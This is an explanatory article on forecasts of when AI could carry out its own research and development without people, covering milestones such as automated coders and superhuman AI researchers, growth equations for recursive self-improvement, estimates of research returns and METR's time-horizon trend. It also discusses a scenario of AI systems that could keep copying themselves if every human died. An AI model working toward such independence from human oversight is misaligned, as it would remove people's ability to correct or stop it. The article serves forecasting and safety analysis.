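# Forecasts of when AI could sustain its own development without human input

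## What it means for AI to develop itself, and what a forecast must specify

AI companies build each new system with help from earlier ones. Their researchers use language models to write code, run experiments and grade results, and they hand over more of this work with every generation. Forecasts of self-sustaining AI development estimate when AI could keep improving without any human contribution.

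AI development "without human input" can mean two different thresholds. At the first, AI systems might do all the intellectual work of building better AI, including coming up with ideas, writing code and evaluating results, while people still manufacture the chips, run the power stations and pay the bills. At the second, AI systems and the machines they control would not need people at all, and could carry on if there were none left. A company could reach the first threshold inside its own data centres, but the second would also take mines, factories and robots. Two forecasters can therefore give dates many years apart without disagreeing, if they mean different thresholds.

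### One turn of the research cycle

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between the two main technical jobs at the leading AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency improvements and assemble datasets.

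A turn of the cycle typically starts when somebody has an idea, such as a change to the way a model learns from its mistakes. An engineer turns it into code. The team tries it on a small model, because a full-sized one would cost too much, and compares the result with an unchanged version. Somebody then has to judge whether the gain is real or comes from luck or a bug, and whether it will survive in a model a thousand times larger. The ideas that pass go into a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the company's next main model. The company deploys that model to customers and to its own staff, who often get it first, and the model then helps with the next turn of the cycle.

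Most AI development is routine. In *Automating AI Research*, an essay in his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that developers usually take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, engineer a fix and scale again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come along only occasionally. Clark infers that AI could push the field forward without being very creative, though more slowly than if it had new ideas of its own. The forecasts depend heavily on whether he is right, because routine engineering is the part of the development cycle that AI has learned fastest.

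The cycle consumes labour, experiment compute, training compute and data. Labour means hours of skilled work by people or AI systems. Experiment compute is the computation a laboratory uses to test ideas, and training compute is the computation it uses for large training runs. Data includes text, worked problems and the simulated environments in which models practise. More of one input can make up for less of another, but only up to a point. A laboratory with a million AI engineers and no spare chips would mainly produce ideas it could not test.

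More chips make AI better, and so do better methods. Forecasters put the two on one scale with a quantity they call effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency here is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a laboratory triples the compute in its training run, and its new methods need half as much compute to match the old performance, its effective compute has grown sixfold. This growth depends partly on how performance is measured, even for the same models. According to Toner and colleagues, some companies use training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text it learns from. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts of AI milestones, notes that nobody can define effective compute without first choosing some measure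 of capability. The group also finds it increasingly doubtful that a single number for training compute determines what a model can do.

### Good's argument, and whose "self" it is

In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

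Good's argument leaves two gaps that modern forecasters have had to fill. First, it starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, whereas AI R&D needs only some human skills, so the loop might begin much earlier than he supposed. Second, it covers designing machines but not building them, and the two thresholds differ on whether AI must do the building too.

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, describes an AI system that improves its own architecture, training or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in that phrase is. He worries that a closed system with nothing to redirect it will behave like a microphone placed in front of its own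 loudspeaker. Many agents with the same training vary little, so they may converge on the same tasks and repeat themselves instead of improving. He adds that what a system can do depends on where we draw its boundaries.

A self-improving system has to include more than the model. A language model is a large file of numbers, and helping to design a successor does not change any of them. Huang's *Recursive Self Improvement* lists other parts that the loop needs: an objective, a source of proposed changes, the code repositories and computing clusters that carry them out, and an evaluator to judge them. At present the proposals come partly from researchers, who choose directions, and partly from coding agents, which implement them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) adds that tools and computing power largely determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon it gets the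 results. The most defensible answer to Salvaggio is that the self-improving system is a company together with its machines and models, and that people are still part of it. The milestones that forecasters use mark how many of those people could leave without development stopping.

### From assistance to self-sufficiency

AI assistance is the earliest milestone, and laboratories are well past it. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D, from a tool that completes an engineer's line of code to a fully automatic laboratory. They mention a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down. A tool with that effect would fall outside the definition, however heavily engineers used it.

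The next milestone is the automated coder, or AC. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A real company would have both and might well keep both, so reaching AC need not lead to layoffs. The group's quantitative *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a more precise test. An AC working alone in a present-day project would be as productive as the project's human coders without AI, while using no more than 5% of the project's compute. The cap excludes systems that could replace the engineers only by using the whole data centre.

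Anthropic is a borderline case. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Whether Claude was an AC depends less on that share than on whether the company would do worse without its engineers or without Claude. If unreviewed code would soon wreck its training runs, the company would need the engineers more, and Claude would not be an AC. No company has a reason to run this test, and a reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that the milestone had been reached.

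A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can build any experiment described to it, as an automated coder (AC) can, but it also has what forecasters call research taste, the ability to set directions, select experiments and learn from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a SAR by the same kind of choice, in which the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. In the AI Futures Model, a SAR must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's compute, show as much research taste as a human team whose every member matched the project's top researcher.

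A project that Anthropic ran in early 2026 came close to SAR but fell short. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, where they proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and outperformed two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and choosing problems is a large part of research taste. Some older forecasts use the name SAR for a different standard. The AI Futures Project's earlier definition required AI to match the best researchers at thirty times their speed and in thirty times their numbers, a far higher bar.

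Clark's own milestone is "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning an AI system powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Unlike SAR, it sets no standard of speed. An AI that built a slightly better successor but took longer than a good human team would meet Clark's definition without qualifying as a SAR. Clark's milestone could therefore arrive before SAR, but not after it, because the AI Futures Project describes a SAR as able to automate AI R&D fully, and such a system could build its own successor.

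A forecast must specify whether a laboratory where people only approve budgets counts as having no human involvement. Toner and colleagues place raising money and buying hardware outside the core of AI R&D, but they list allocating computing resources among the research scientist's tasks. By that division, a board that approves one annual sum is only funding the research, while a committee that reads forty proposals and gives computing time to six is still doing research. Clark raises another doubtful case, a small model that trains its own successor from start to finish. He expects this sooner than the same feat at the frontier, where models cost far more and draw on the work of many people, and he treats it as a proof of concept.

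Under the milestones described so far, people may still be making the chips. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a milestone there that rules this out, a self-sufficient AI population. AI systems meet it if, were every human to die suddenly, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, starting with the chips, power supply and robots already in place. The definition does not require the systems to improve themselves. Cotra expects that they would do so quickly, but she wanted a minimal threshold.

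Self-sufficiency also differs from AC and SAR because it depends on how AI systems are deployed as well as what they are able to do. AI systems might be able to build and maintain power stations through robots, for example, while people still kept that job for themselves. If the people died, the systems might not manage to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra would not count such systems as self-sufficient, although she allows that they might improvise a way out. She sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains about as fast as they become able to, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also expects a period in which a few people still do odd tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

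### How to read a forecast

A full forecast is a probability distribution over the years in which the milestone might arrive, and a single year leaves out most of that information. Forecasters usually summarize the distribution with three dates. They give a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive by the 10th percentile, a 50% chance by the median, and a 90% chance by the 90th percentile. The remaining 10% is the chance that it arrives later or never.

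Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave such a forecast for AC in December 2025, which he has since revised. He put the 10th percentile about a year and a half away, the median six and a half years away, and the 90th percentile nearly sixty years away. Quoting only the median would hide the real chance he gave to AC arriving very soon or beyond most readers' lifetimes. The distribution stretches further towards late dates because AC cannot arrive before the forecast is made but could be delayed indefinitely. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project added that growth in compute and human labour slows further into the future, which spreads the later probability over more years. Evidence that a milestone is further off can therefore also make a forecaster less certain of its date.

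A forecast must also specify whether it is the forecaster's own estimate or a model's output. Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than his model's because he allowed for errors in the model and for data shortages the model left out. The wording of the question can change the answer much more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was almost seventy years earlier than the median date for machines taking over every occupation.

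A forecast must also specify its conditions, including whether it allows for slowdowns that aren't technical. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never been clear whether its dates described what would actually happen or what would happen if only technical difficulty held AI back. Its supplementary notes had implied that the dates were adjusted for other slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. It settled on forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues likewise assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they forecast SAR that November.

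Turning a conditional forecast into a plain one takes two more numbers:

P(milestone) = P(no slowdown) × P(milestone, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(milestone, given a slowdown)

A hypothetical forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows development down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the forecaster also thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The forecaster's median arrival time is then before that date assuming no slowdown, but after it once the chance of a slowdown is included.

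## The condition for a self-sustaining research loop

Economists who model AI research have found that an intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it unquestionably would. Every improvement in AI software lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones. It also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Research speeds up only if having more or better researchers outweighs the added difficulty.

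This condition matters more for what happens after AI takes over AI R&D than for when it takes over. Two forecasters can agree on the year a superhuman AI researcher will arrive but disagree about whether far more capable systems will follow within months or decades.

### The growth equation

Most of the models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives technology. Let S be software efficiency and L be research labour. Then

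growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, a team of constant size progresses half as fast after each doubling of software efficiency.

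A company that relies on people can keep the growth rate steady only by hiring. Each time S doubles, L has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to offset the added difficulty. Forecasters summarize this trade-off as the returns to research, r = λ/β. When growth is steady, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If an AI researcher needs half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives

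growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises with S if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. It stays constant if r is 1 and falls if r is less than 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of software efficiency takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.2 | 12 | 16.2 |
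| Third | 8.7 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 7.4 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 6.3 | 12 | 39.4 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 119 |

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it. This factor is 0.85 when r = 1.3 and 1.35 when r = 0.7.

Even with r below 1, the loop slows but never quite stops, and it might start very fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. Present systems use roughly 500,000 tokens for a day's worth of research. That output would therefore equal the work of 20 million researchers, provided that AI becomes good enough to do the job at today's running costs. A slowing loop that started with such a workforce could make a great deal of progress before its pace fell back to today's.

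Chan and colleagues also use the equation to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Jones's model keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers duplicate work. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. An estimate of r, the ratio of λ to β, is enough to determine whether progress accelerates but not how soon it reaches a given speed, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

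### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

The equation so far leaves out experiments, which also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

To include them, the model needs a measure of research effort that combines labour with experiment compute, E. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45 in his model:

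research effort = L^0.55 × E^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If E stays fixed while L rises with S, the growth equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(0.55λ − β)

Growth now speeds up only if 0.55λ is greater than β, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In the r = 1.3 example from the table, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last, instead of 15% less time.

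E may not stay fixed, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson (2025) use this point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that fixed computing power need not prevent an explosion. If a laboratory can test its ideas on models of constant ability, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of tests that the same chips can run. E then rises along with L, and the required r falls back to 1. But if tests are informative only on models near the size of the company's largest, each test takes a fixed share of the compute in a main training run, so better software does not increase the number of tests.

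Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much small experiments reveal about what works at the frontier. The experiments may reveal little, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and more research could improve their extrapolations. The disagreement is about how research works in practice, and companies could probably settle much of it from their own records.

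In the strictest case, labour cannot replace experiments at all, so research goes at the pace of whichever input is scarcer. Once a company has more AI researchers than experiments for them to run, further researchers add nothing, and the growth rate is c × E^λ × S^(−β). If E is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as S rises, so no value of r is large enough to sustain the loop.

Greenblatt's formula lies between the strict case and the original equation. It keeps the weights on labour and compute fixed, however unequal the two inputs become. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute than the formula assumes, compute becomes more important as AI researchers multiply, and the required r keeps rising above 1.8. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. Their estimates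 range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers in those areas grew. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

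*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects their estimate and others by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds Tadepalli's own.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
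| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. Its central estimate is also the only one above 1.8, which it barely exceeds.

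These numbers probably overstate what software could do on fixed chips, because they come from years in which computing power grew fast. Some improvements help only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without individual innovations, and accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli estimates that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Without more chips, much of this gain might never have appeared. But Cunningham and colleagues caution that laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods.

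Other errors could push r the other way. According to Chan and colleagues, most estimates leave out improvements companies make after the main training run, such as further training and better tools. The counts of researchers are also rough, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. Most estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, although the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it.

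Using the single number r also assumes that a larger workforce can substitute for a more able one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore replaces r with two ratios, both of which must exceed 1. His efficiency ratio, the 1.07 in the table, measures whether AI becomes cheaper to run fast enough to keep the workforce growing. His capability ratio measures whether AI learns to do new research tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human tasks from holding up the rest. He estimates it at 3.45, based on growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish.

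Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He does not treat this figure as a probability because it depends on ranges he chose. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. His model omits the compute needed for experiments, which may make an explosion look easier than it is. But it also omits the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person, which would make an explosion easier.

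### Why a model's infinity is not a forecast

In the r = 1.3 column of the table, each doubling is 15% shorter than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 81 months. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an early calculation of this kind in 1985, which the philosopher Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When Solomonoff wrote, computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI did the work of improving them, each doubling would also double the speed of the AI researchers and halve the time to the next one. The doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and computer speed would become infinite after four years, at what Solomonoff called an "infinity point". In the growth equation, this is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, with no increase in difficulty.

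Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a general formula. Suppose that capability I increases at a rate of at least a × I^p, where p is greater than 1. It then becomes infinite no later than

T = I(0)^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1))

where I(0) is the starting level. Solomonoff's case has p = 2, and the formula returns his four years. For software efficiency, p is 1 + λ − β, so the requirement that p exceed 1 is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1.

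Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. An equation can fit well for a while and then fail, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food. Something missing from the equation must therefore limit growth before the blow-up date. In the r = 1.3 example, the tenth doubling would take less than three months. Frontier training runs can already take three months or more, so for the equation to hold until then, improvements would have to arrive faster than companies can now train a model to use them.

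Ord makes this limit precise using the generation time, which is how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. If it cannot fall below some minimum, whether a month or a minute, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the individual gains are. Capability could become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrank quickly towards zero. Ord thinks it more plausible that progress will accelerate as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast but constant growth rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. In Jafari and colleagues' framework, physical caps on power, memory and bandwidth also rule out infinite capability in finite time.

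Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes, which becomes infinite once the system reaches 100% accuracy on a given kind of task.

### How strong the loop is now

Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also test whether the loop could already sustain itself while people do part of the work. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Models gain roughly 6.5 points on the index when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which implies a return to research of about 1. Research effort therefore has to grow by another factor of 2.7 to produce the next gain of the same size, or about 15% per point. For the loop to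 sustain itself, the better models have to supply all of that growth.

The gains so far fall short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over that period. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this, but even if it were true, the gain would be about 9% per point, a little over half of what is required for the loop to sustain itself. They expect the gain per point to rise, because newer models add more to research than older ones did.

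They also warn that the loop could pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI helps most with work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and some of that work has limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can only get twice as fast. The evaluation group METR saw something similar when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the returns to human labour ran out.

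Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related threshold by a different route. His reproduction number works like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle.

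Burtsev shows that rapid progress is poor evidence that R has passed 1. More chips and staff speed up both the benefits of each gain and the exhaustion of ideas, so a company can advance quickly without any self-amplification. R can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research tool, an extra gain cannot double in less than about ten months, however many researchers the company adds. The amplification may also be temporary, because σ rises as a line of research runs out.

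Several loops that are each too weak to pass the threshold can also pass it together. In Burtsev's model, this can happen when laboratories learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair has a combined number of 1.1, which a test confined to one company would not show.

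Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the whole economy in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the method uses a matrix, or table of numbers, showing how strongly each stock, such as software or chips, speeds up the growth of every other. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1. According to Chan and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This weakens the argument based on a fixed supply of chips, although chip factories take years to build and the wider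 loop would run much more slowly than the software one.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Naam (2026) uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues but concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that AI's impressive output has brought sharply diminishing returns, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

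Under the growth equation, a research team of constant size makes progress more and more slowly. Leading companies have avoided this slowdown by doubling or tripling their staff and chips every year. When they can no longer do so, AI labour will have to make up for the lost growth before it can speed up progress.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers now. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop falls short of sustaining itself by a factor of less than two, but those figures are based on the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using 1.4 in the same calculation gives about 2% per point, which is roughly seven times too little and within Naam's range.

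A stronger reply to Naam disputes his claim that even fully autonomous research would not cause a runaway explosion. The measurements come from companies where people still do or supervise much of the work, and AI's help may grow steeply as the last human tasks disappear. In Tadepalli's model, cutting the share of research tasks that only people can do from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling on research speed at least tenfold, if there is enough AI labour to use it. Ord adds a mathematical argument that whether a process runs away depends on the whole course of the feedback, so measurements over a limited period are evidence but cannot confirm or rule out an explosion. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

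In his introduction to the essay, Smith called himself agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. He also questioned how much the dispute matters in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. Ord's arithmetic supports this second point, because even a constant tenfold speed-up in research from AI would bring a decade of progress at the old pace every year.

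## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish

To predict when an automated coder (AC) will arrive, forecasters need a measure that has grown regularly for years, and they must be able to guess what its value will be when the AC arrives. Many use the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given probability. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

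### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can score. It pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt them with the same instructions and tools the AI will get. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time its own testers took.

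The model then attempts the same tasks. METR first connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns their results, and fixes obvious problems on a small practice set. The model then attempts each task six times independently, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

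P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which it gives 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, so its b was about 0.6. The curve gives that model a 92% chance on a 12-minute task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task.

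On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Tasks of the same length can also differ in how likely an AI is to complete them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work as single tasks, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

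### The trend since 2019

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. In January 2026, METR revised its task set, which grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The recent trend became steeper, as these doubling times in days show.

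| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The models behind the two columns largely overlap, so much of the difference comes from the tasks. On the revised set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks that the new tasks differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. (The figure since 2019 did not change partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.)

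| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

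Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 came from passing through this range. But growth did not slow afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew twelvefold in about a year, doubling roughly every three months.

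METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every four months from February would have reached 40 hours in September, so the newest models are close to the earlier trend.

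This growth has surprised even people who follow the measure closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March her forecast already looked much too conservative.

### From one hour to one working year

A simple forecast of AC needs a starting horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time. Suppose that an AC needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Opus 4.6 started at 1.2 hours in February 2026, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 1,670. The number of doublings is

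log₂(2,000 / 1.2) ≈ 10.7

At four months each, they take 43 months and end in September 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the total is

4 × (1 − 0.9^10.7) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months

which ends in May 2028. The table adds some slower cases.

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 27 | May 2028 |
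| Always 4 months | 43 | September 2029 |
| 4 months for a year, then 7 months | 66 | August 2031 |
| Starts at 4 months, then 10% longer each time | 71 | January 2032 |
| Starts at 4 months, then 20% longer each time | 121 | March 2036 |

The November results barely change these dates. If the newest models' 50% horizon is 40 hours and their 80% horizon is still a tenth of that, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and needs nine more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take until July 2029. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the one before, it would take until September 2028.

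The ratio between the two horizons is uncertain. It was about ten for Opus 4.6 but five and a half for GPT-5. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used results on other benchmarks to estimate an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. If that horizon then doubled every four months, it would reach a working year in early 2029.

### What horizon an automated coder would need

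Nobody knows whether one working year is the right requirement. When Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project updated his forecast in early 2026, he cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had no measurement he could use to check either figure. To time such tasks, METR would have to pay people for years. Work of that length also usually involves colleagues, while METR's tasks are for one person working alone.

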